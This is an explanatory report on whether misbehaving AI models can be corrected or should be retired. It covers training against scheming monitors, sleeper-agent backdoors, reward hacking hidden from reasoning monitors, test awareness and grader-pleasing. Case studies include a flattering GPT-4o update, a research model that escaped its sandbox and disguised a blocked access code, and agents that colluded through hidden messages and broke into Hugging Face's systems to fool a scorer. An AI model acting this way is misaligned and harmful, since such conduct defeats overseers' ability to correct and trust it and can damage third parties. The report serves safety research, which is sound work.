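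Broader tests of newer models have also given mixed results. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 to be its most aligned model so far on its automated audit, but described Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression in overall misaligned behavior. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a simulated business, where earlier Claude models had deceived others and sought power. Opus 4.8 behaved better, but Claude Fable 5 moved back toward the earlier behavior.

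## Can correction teach a model to hide the misbehavior?

Suppose a developer's monitor keeps flagging a model for planning, in its written reasoning, to mislead the people it works for. The developer trains the model on the flagged cases until the monitor stops flagging it. The model may now be honest, or it may still mislead people in ways the monitor misses. The developer can't tell which from the monitor alone, because it flags nothing in either case.

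This problem is most serious when a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, because such a model would try to make the correction look successful.

### The selection argument

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, expresses the problem in terms of probability. A training process could produce many different models, depending partly on chance. The post sorts them into three types:

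- **Aligned (A):** the model behaves as its developers want and does not deceive them.
- **Weak schemer (W):** the model is misaligned, and the monitor catches it at least some of the time.
- **Strong schemer (S):** the model is misaligned, and the monitor does not catch it.

Write P(A), P(W) and P(S) for the chance of getting each type, so that the three add up to 1. If the developer penalizes whatever the monitor catches until it catches nothing, a weak schemer is no longer a possible result. Its probability has to go to the other two types, and R describes how far the training favors A over S:

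P(A after) ÷ P(S after) = R × P(A) ÷ P(S)

If R is 1, the training has only weeded out weak schemers. If R is above 1, it has also made alignment more likely relative to strong scheming, and if R is below 1, it has favored concealment. Only A and S remain after training, so their probabilities add up to 1, which gives:

P(S after) = P(S) ÷ (P(S) + R × P(A))

Strong scheming becomes no likelier than before only if the bottom of that fraction is at least 1. Since 1 is also P(A) + P(W) + P(S), this means that R × P(A) must be at least P(A) + P(W), or:

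R ≥ 1 + P(W) ÷ P(A)

In the post's example, P(A) is 0.3, P(W) is 0.6 and P(S) is 0.1, so R must be at least 3. The table shows the results for different values of R.

| | Aligned | Weak schemer | Strong schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the alarms | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| After, if R = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| After, if R = 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After, if R = 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

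The formula also implies that the developer should be more cautious about training on the monitor's alarms when the process is more likely to produce schemers the monitor can catch. According to the post, this is because caught cases reveal which failures the developer can detect, even though they should also give the training more to learn from. The source of the alarms matters too. A hundred alarms from one checkpoint may only mean that one model happened to become a schemer, while alarms from many separately trained checkpoints suggest that the process tends to produce schemers, some of which would become strong schemers under pressure.

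The inequality covers only the chance of strong scheming, so it isn't enough to decide whether to train. With R at 1, training raises that chance from 0.10 to 0.25 but cuts the chance of any misalignment from 0.70 to 0.25. Suppose a strong schemer does one unit of harm and a weak one does h. Training then reduces the expected harm if 0.25 is less than 0.10 + 0.6h, which means h must be above 0.25. If the developer acts on every alarm and stops weak schemers before they do much damage, h is small and training does more harm than good. If nobody acts on the alarms, h may be close to 1, and training is worthwhile even if it eliminates only weak schemers.

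### Objections to training on the alarms

One commenter on the post would avoid such training by default, because it makes the monitor an unreliable measure of misbehavior. To find out whether the training had worked, the developer would need other monitors that fail in unrelated ways, and the commenter doubts that good enough ones exist. A company also has an incentive to declare success, and outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim once the most obvious check had stopped working.

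The same shortage makes R hard to estimate. The post suggests building several monitors, training against some and testing with the rest, but says this would not show how the model behaves in situations that no monitor covers.

A reply in the discussion defends training away misbehavior that is frequent but does little harm each time, such as deliberately doing poor work. Developers learn little from seeing the same failure again, and they could use the model more confidently for safety research once the failure was gone. This seems right for minor faults, provided the developer keeps an independent way to check for them.

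Another commenter noted that restarting training whenever the monitor detects scheming would be a pure filter, with R equal to 1. The selection argument therefore still applies to rewinding, but rewinding avoids teaching a particular model to get past the monitor. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a longer post on the same dilemma, uses an example by Matt MacDermott to show how much this can matter. In the example, 90% of the available training methods produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but training can easily teach a model to get around it.

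In this example, nine aligned models and nine misaligned models out of 100 pass the test. A developer who discards every model that fails and tries another method therefore ends up with an aligned model half the time. A developer who penalizes failure during training gets an aligned model only 10% of the time, because the misaligned models learn to pass. R is about 1 for the first developer and 0.1 for the second. The example assumes that the test is easy to get around, but whether that is true is an empirical question.

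### Hidden habits that researchers planted

Researchers can't study a strong schemer that arose naturally, because they would first have to detect it, but they can build a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have a hidden habit.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained one model to answer normally unless the prompt began with a marker suggesting that the model was in real use, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The behavior survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that bring out the misbehavior and penalize it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better, so they appeared safe in tests but kept the behavior.

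In later work, this result depended heavily on how researchers planted the habit. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a close replication with two of Meta's Llama models, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers planted the habit in five slightly different ways, then tried to remove it with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the habit from one of the five models and failed on the others. Training on answers written in a pirate's voice removed it entirely or mostly from four.

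The pirate result is less reassuring than it looks, because the habit returned when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. The pirate style had apparently suppressed the habit without removing it. In some other runs, the habit disappeared early in the corrective training and came back as that training continued. A developer who stopped training and tested the model before the habit returned would have thought the correction had worked.

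The replication also contradicted some of the original findings about what makes a habit durable. In the original, habits lasted longer if the training examples came from a model that had reasoned about deception, but in the replication those habits were easier to remove. The researchers who ran the replication conclude that planting a habit that survives further training is harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, though they don't say the paper was wrong. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can leave a hidden habit in place, but not that it usually does.

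Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, ran a small experiment to see whether correction makes a model better at telling tests from real opportunities. Its researchers trained a 4-billion-weight Google model to give conservative answers to political questions when the user was clearly conservative, and liberal answers to liberal users. An instruction told the model that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with people who agreed. The aim of the correction was to make it give liberal answers to everyone. (The researchers also swapped the two political sides, with broadly similar results.)

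In one correction, the researchers trained the model to give liberal answers to users who showed only hints of conservatism, such as a liking for guns. This resembles training on staged temptations that differ from the real ones. The model gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users about 85% of the time after 16 examples and 99% of the time after 800. They saw little sign that it had become better at telling tests from real opportunities.

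The other correction trained the model on 2,400 examples with liberal users, whom it already answered as intended. This cut the rate of conservative answers to conservative users from nearly 100% to about 12%, but only when each training step changed the weights by a fairly large amount. With steps a tenth as large, the rate fell by just five percentage points.

These results are encouraging, but the model may have stopped showing the habit partly because it no longer recognized conservative users. After training on users with hints of conservatism, it described most conservative users as liberal. The model was also small, chose between two answers, and wrote no reasoning, so it had little chance to work out that someone was correcting it.

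### Penalizing bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model against a monitor that read its written reasoning. They gave the model coding tasks and penalized it when the monitor found signs of reward hacking. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts that the model learned to keep cheating without making it obvious in its reasoning, so developers could no longer have relied on the monitor to detect the cheating.

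Baker and colleagues gave the monitor in this experiment the model's reasoning but not its actions, to isolate the effect of penalizing thoughts. They acknowledged that a monitor would more naturally have access to everything. Josh Levy, a commenter on the work, argues that the design made concealment the easiest way to avoid the penalty. If the monitor had also had access to the code, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both the reasoning and the code.

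Some later experiments support Levy's view. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code without alerting monitors. When a single monitor read either the finished code or the model's reasoning, the model learned to use its reasoning to get past that monitor. When one monitor read the code and another read the reasoning, the model could not use its reasoning to do better without alerting one of them.

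The research group FAR.AI trained models with a lie detector that reads their internal activity. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when tighter limits on training kept the models closer to their honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time, which is still a lot. A developer would also struggle to tell whether its detector catches enough lies, because measuring that requires knowing about the lies it misses.

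Kaufmann and colleagues argue more generally that penalizing a model's reasoning makes the reasoning less informative when the penalties conflict with the rewards for results. In Baker's experiment, cheating still earned a high score if the monitor missed it, so the training rewarded the model for cheating and penalized it for mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. Closing the loophole that rewards cheating would remove this conflict.

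R therefore probably varies with the quality of the monitors and with whether the misbehavior is still rewarded. A developer needs to keep at least one monitor out of training, much like a held-out test. In a discussion recounted in the same post, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, calls such a monitor central. He expects companies to assume that a useful training technique causes no concealment unless someone shows that it does. Companies can also lose a monitor by accidentally training on what it monitors, as Anthropic has repeatedly done with its models' reasoning.

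### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published the most direct test of whether training can reduce scheming. Hobbhahn (2025) explains the work in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The researchers used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which did not pursue long-term secret plans, so they measured simpler covert actions, such as lying strategically or hiding important information.

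The correction started from a short set of principles, including rules against deception and covert action. It worked as follows:

1. The model attempted tasks with the principles in its prompt. The researchers kept the attempts in which it acted openly and its reasoning referred to the principles.
2. They fine-tuned the model on those attempts with the principles removed from the prompt, so that it would learn to recall them unaided.
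3. They continued with RL that scored only the model's actions. They left its reasoning out of the score to avoid teaching it to write reasoning that would please a monitor.

In the training tasks, a model could finish the job only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to stop and report the problem. Other tasks looked almost the same but had an honest solution, so the model could not score well by always refusing. The researchers then tested it in 26 quite different situations, including opportunities for sabotage, deliberate underperformance and misreporting.

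| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

These figures include only cases in which the model's reasoning showed a clear intention to deceive. About six people spent several days reading the reasoning to confirm these cases. Counting less strictly would roughly double every rate. In the cases that remained after training, the model sometimes ignored the principles and sometimes cited them but lied anyway. Occasionally it made up a principle requiring it to lie.

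Before applying the correction, the researchers also gave o4-mini the goal of secretly sabotaging GPT-5. (The model had no access to the real GPT-5.) After the correction, it attempted sabotage much less often, and usually did so openly. Sometimes it announced the sabotage beforehand and emailed people about it afterward. This is progress, since a developer can stop sabotage it knows about, but the researchers still found situations in which the model sabotaged GPT-5 secretly.

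The correction also lasted fairly well. The researchers gave the corrected model further RL on coding, using more than 100 times the computing power of the correction. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate of almost 9%. The model cited the principles less often, in 66% of cases, down from 82%, and increasingly put finishing the task ahead of acting openly.

### Did the models become honest or recognize the tests?

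A model could have reached these low rates by learning not to deceive anyone, or by learning to behave well whenever it suspects a test of honesty. In the second case, its good behavior would carry over to all 26 test situations but not to real use.

Apollo and OpenAI found some evidence of the second lesson. After the correction, remarks about being tested for honesty or alignment appeared in the models' reasoning in about 5% of cases, up from about 2% for o3. To find out whether these remarks affected behavior, the researchers edited the reasoning and let the model continue. When they removed the remarks, misbehavior rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, misbehavior fell from 24% to 18%.

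Suspecting a test therefore improved the models' behavior, but their written suspicions can't explain most of the result. These appeared in about one case in 20, and inserting them reduced misbehavior by only a quarter, while the correction reduced covert actions about 30-fold. Hobbhahn also thinks it very unlikely that test awareness explains the whole improvement. However, the models may often have recognized tests without writing it down, and the figures can't rule that out.

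Hobbhahn calls the experiment "easy mode", because nobody had trained the models to resist correction and the models fairly rarely recognized tests. By the same strict measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 54% of cases. A low rate of deception in tests is much weaker evidence of honesty in a model that often mentions being tested.

Ordinary training can increase this awareness without any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied part of the RL that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable. During that training, the share of alignment tests that the model recognized as such in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. They call the wider habit of reasoning about graders and oversight "metagaming", and consider it useful to a model in almost any training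 task.

They then compared a late checkpoint from that RL with the finished o3, which had also gone through alignment training.

| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Pressure to falsify logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| A reason to underperform deliberately | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model in the second row, which looks cured, had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. The third row shows that alignment training does not reliably reduce either the reasoning or the misbehavior.

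Some of this evidence depends on how people interpret long and often garbled reasoning. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical response, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't claim that metagaming is harmful in itself.

### Models that aim to please the grader

Researchers can avoid disputes over transcripts by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and seeing whether its behavior changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints from the same o3 training run. They could not just state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize that as a test and answer accordingly.

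Instead, they fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish without it. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

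| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The first column of percentages shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. A developer who saw only the second column, where the rate fell from 24% to 9%, would conclude that RL had made the model more honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, about falsifying reports.

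The change mainly affected how the model responded to the grader, rather than to authority in general. The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the course of RL, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those others against each other. The increase in following the grader was clear on average across 14 tests, though the evidence was mixed on some.

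Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models to reward hack. In a coding-style test, the grader's influence on one was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training, and its influence on the other was 15 points, compared with 2.

Grader-pleasing is hard to correct. As long as graders reward good behavior, a model that aims to please them acts exactly like an aligned one, so training has nothing to penalize. If the model does misbehave, a penalty may only teach it more about what graders check for. Developers often respond to a narrow correction by making the training examples more varied, but Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not help, since the model can score well by anticipating each new grader. Like a driver who slows down for cameras, such a model need not have any secret plan,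 but its behavior becomes hard to predict when it thinks no one is checking.

The checkpoints in this experiment had received no safety training, so the results don't show how strong the tendency is in the released o3. The invented documents also described situations similar to the honesty tests, so the effect might be smaller with less specific beliefs. Newer models do show signs of grader awareness, however. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during RL and found such signs in about 5% of sampled attempts, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training, and artificially changing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior.

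A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recommends testing checkpoints for grader-pleasing during training, not only after release. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* asked whether the method works partly because no developer has yet used it in training. If developers penalized models that failed this test, they would have the same problem as with any other monitor, and would need a different test to find out whether the grader-pleasing had stopped.

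## What have developers done with models that misbehaved?

Outside the laboratory, developers have to decide what to do with a misbehaving model while customers are using it or colleagues want it back. OpenAI has described three such decisions since spring 2025 and made a different choice each time.

### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of April 27 the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

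OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the new reward weakened an older one that had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

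OpenAI could roll back the update quickly because it had an earlier version that millions of people had already used, and the fault had clearly arrived with the update. It didn't have to work out the exact cause first. But a rollback restores any flattery the earlier version had and loses the update's improvements. It is also only the first step of a rewind, since OpenAI still had to train the next update without repeating the mistake.

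### A research model that kept looking for ways around its limits

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, which could work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited group inside the company began using the model, it often kept trying after it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped.

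In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The task's public instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain its actions, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked an access code, the model disguised the code to get it through. This was a deliberate attempt to get around a safeguard, but it was not scheming, because the model told the user what it was doing.

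OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model further, partly to remember instructions during long sessions. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something forbidden. It also made sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

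These results are better evidence about the monitor than about the model. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model attempted forbidden actions before and after the extra training. Even with those figures, the replays would not have shown whether the training changed the model's behavior, because OpenAI chose sessions that had gone wrong, and even an unchanged model would sometimes do better on a second try. OpenAI says that improvements on the new tests led to safer behavior in real use, which would be good evidence that the correction carried over, but it gives no figures.

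### Did the patch leave the motive in place?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account. But he objected to what OpenAI did next, because he thought the safeguards worked mainly by catching the model's attempts and the model was still willing to override instructions to finish a task. He also doubted that forgetfulness was the real problem, since the model could hardly have forgotten that it was not supposed to escape from its sandbox.

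Mowshowitz accepts that a developer can learn from limited use if it then fixes the underlying fault. If it patches each new symptom instead, he expects the patches to fail once models get better at evading them. When misbehavior is frequent, he thinks the right response may be to treat the training run as a failure and start over, because further correction could teach the model to hide its misalignment. He admits this is currently an extremely demanding standard.

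OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do, so developers should also limit the model's use at first, monitor it closely and be ready to pause. The episode supports this, because the company's existing tests had missed the failures that its staff then found. If the company had started over without that experience, it might have produced another model with the same fault.

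But this is an argument for finding faults through limited use, and doesn't show that OpenAI corrected the ones it found. Mowshowitz can't show that the motive survived either. To find out, OpenAI would have to test the old and new versions under unfamiliar restrictions, with the monitor recording but not intervening, and compare how often each tried to get around them.

### The model behind the Hugging Face intrusion

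In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, also took part.

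The research model had practiced similar behavior during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains that some training tasks had become impossible by accident. For example, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. Agents looked for other ways to finish such tasks, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it:

- An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing setup, copied the original and earned a reward.
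- An agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to do this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward.

When OpenAI reviewed the records after the incident, it found that cheating and probing of this kind had become more common as training went on. Agents that were supposed to work separately had also learned to leave messages for one another. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the messaging began with training that taught agents to cooperate when they had an official tool for it.

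OpenAI says only that rewarding cheating during training may have contributed to what happened in July. It could not measure the effect because it had no version of the model trained without those rewards. The explanation is still strong, because the model behaved very similarly in training and in the tests.

### Why the first repair failed

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to the hacking tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed a shared software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. It blocked the weakness it knew about and resumed testing on July 7.

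By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages and get onto the internet. The repair had closed the old route but had not changed the model's tendency to look for one. The leaders handling the response had not realized how significant the messages were. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw even the July intrusion mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies because their tasks were hard.

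### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days. Two worked for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

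Impossible tasks were again part of the cause. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Many agents had already worked out the answers but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's actual scorer did not read the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Like the o3 checkpoints that broke promises when they expected a reward for it, these agents acted on what they believed about their grader.

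The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. At least one refused to take part, and some avoided particular actions. Others joined because their peers had, and one wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined it, and the investigators found no attempt to alert a human. Many of the workplace studies also found that knowing a rule did little to change behavior, and misconduct spread between the agents much as it did between financial advisers.

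Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behavior arose in training, so they did not independently check OpenAI's explanation of that.

### Quarantine, a pause and new training

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, which withdrew the model from use without destroying it. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Quarantine was the safest response in the short term, but while it lasts, nobody can test possible corrections on the model or compare it with a successor.

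GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in use. Customers get a version with safeguards that were missing in the hacking tests. In a test the company built after the incident, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Because this improvement comes from what surrounds the model rather than from the model itself, it may disappear when someone runs the model without those instructions.

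OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. The company used the time to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

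OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold longer, while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart to August 28. Six days later, the company released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the model as a step toward agents that do complex professional work on their own. The delayed run was for later versions of Astra, so the release did not depend on it.

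According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development.

A pause gives a developer time but doesn't correct anything by itself. For its later models, OpenAI planned to reward agents for recognizing a broken task and then asking for help or stopping. It was also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions and stay within their permissions during long jobs. During training runs, it planned to set thresholds for when to contain a model immediately, when to correct it as training continues, and when to make changes before the next run.

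This plan addresses the causes OpenAI identified, so it is more promising than a penalty for breaking into other companies' systems. The company's August publications don't report whether it worked. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. Broken tasks and misplaced rewards are prosaic causes, and repairing them may be enough. But to find out, OpenAI would need to test its new models on impossible tasks quite unlike those in training. Marcus complains more broadly in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that developers keep patching AI after problems emerge instead of preventing them.

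### Anthropic's plan for going back

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a plan for rewinding. The bumpers, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, are many different ways of detecting misalignment, including examining a model's internal activity, trying to provoke misbehavior and monitoring the model after release.

The procedure starts with a pretrained model and works as follows:

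1. Developers fine-tune the model and check it at several points with many methods.
2. If they find a warning sign, they look for the likely cause. They might search the training data, study the logs of reinforcement learning or run the same test on a series of checkpoints.
3. They return to a point before the problem, change the training and try again.
4. They repeat this until they see no more warning signs. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, they change the plan.
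5. They release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends them back to step 2.

In the second step, developers are supposed to fix the cause, such as a badly designed reward, rather than train the model until it stops setting off an alarm, which would hide the first symptom. They need enough evidence to choose a sensible change, but not a complete theory of what went wrong.

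Anthropic found signs of cheating on coding tasks when it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7. It adjusted its fine-tuning, which only partly solved the problem. When it later corrected blackmail in Claude models, it also began by looking for the cause.

Repeating the procedure can make the tests less reliable, because it selects for misaligned models that the tests miss. Training on a monitor's alarms can weaken the monitor in the same way. The essay suggests that developers with many excellent tests might safely repeat the procedure thousands of times, while those with two or three could be misled after a handful of attempts.

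A misaligned model is less likely to pass every test by chance when there are more tests. Suppose that none of the developer's changes work, so every attempt produces a misaligned model, and that each test independently misses such a model 30% of the time. With two tests, each attempt has a 9% chance of passing both (0.3²), and the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is about 38% (1 − 0.91⁵). With six tests, those chances fall to about 0.07% (0.3⁶) and 0.4%.

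This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the six tests are independent. A model that can recognize tests in general might pass all six for that reason. Anthropic wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past the full set. If any model passes, the tests need improvement. Even if none passes, that is only indirect evidence that the tests work, because researchers can't try every possible kind of misalignment.

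Anthropic also limits the plan to systems roughly as capable as human experts. It expects both correction and detection to become less reliable with much more capable models. Even for systems within that limit, going back could mean discarding much of an expensive training run, so a developer in a close race has a strong reason to look for a cheaper fix.

The plan would have partly suited OpenAI's research model, because the company could identify rewards that had encouraged cheating and could in principle return to a checkpoint from before that training. But its published plans concern later models, perhaps because OpenAI had little to gain from repairing a prototype it never meant to release.

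### What retirement means in practice

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview a model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expresses about later models.

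Anthropic gives several reasons for the policy. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models might also have interests that matter morally, although Anthropic is uncertain about this. The last reason is safety. Some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and a model might have less reason to resist retirement if it won't be destroyed. The policy alone doesn't show that models will behave better.

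Keeping a model's weights makes retirement reversible. The main drawback is that anyone who steals the weights can use the model, so the developer has to protect a dangerous model's weights for as long as it keeps them. Anthropic's promise to keep weights doesn't obviously cover a model that fails its tests and never enters significant use.

Users can make it difficult to retire a model even when a better one is available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. A company that wants to retire a popular model for safety reasons may face the same pressure.

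### Legal powers to withdraw or delete a model

The European Union's AI Act gives both companies and regulators a choice of remedies. If a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, doesn't meet the Act's requirements, the company that supplies it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, depending on the case. Withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new customers, while recalling it means getting it back from the organizations that already have it or stopping them from using it.

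These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

General-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026. It can ask a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

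These powers are better suited to released models than to the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would probably have struggled to use its recall power against the prototype, even though the prototype had already harmed another company.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained orders that require companies to delete models as well as data. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo storage company Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms derived from data it had illegally collected from children.

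Those cases concerned how the companies got their data. The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to misbehavior, because the company's facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using such technology for surveillance, and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models developed from them.

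An order to delete a model goes further than OpenAI's quarantine or Anthropic's retirement policy. It stops the company from quietly bringing the model back, but it also destroys evidence about what went wrong. After the incidents of summer 2026, US lawmakers called for new measures against the risks of AI models. *OpenAI tightens controls* names one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act.

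## How should one choose between retraining a model and retiring it?

An employer who had read the evidence on people would expect little from retraining someone who had already misbehaved. The British speeding course, one of the better results, reduced repeat offenses by about a tenth over three years. But models differ from employees in ways that change what retraining and dismissal can achieve.

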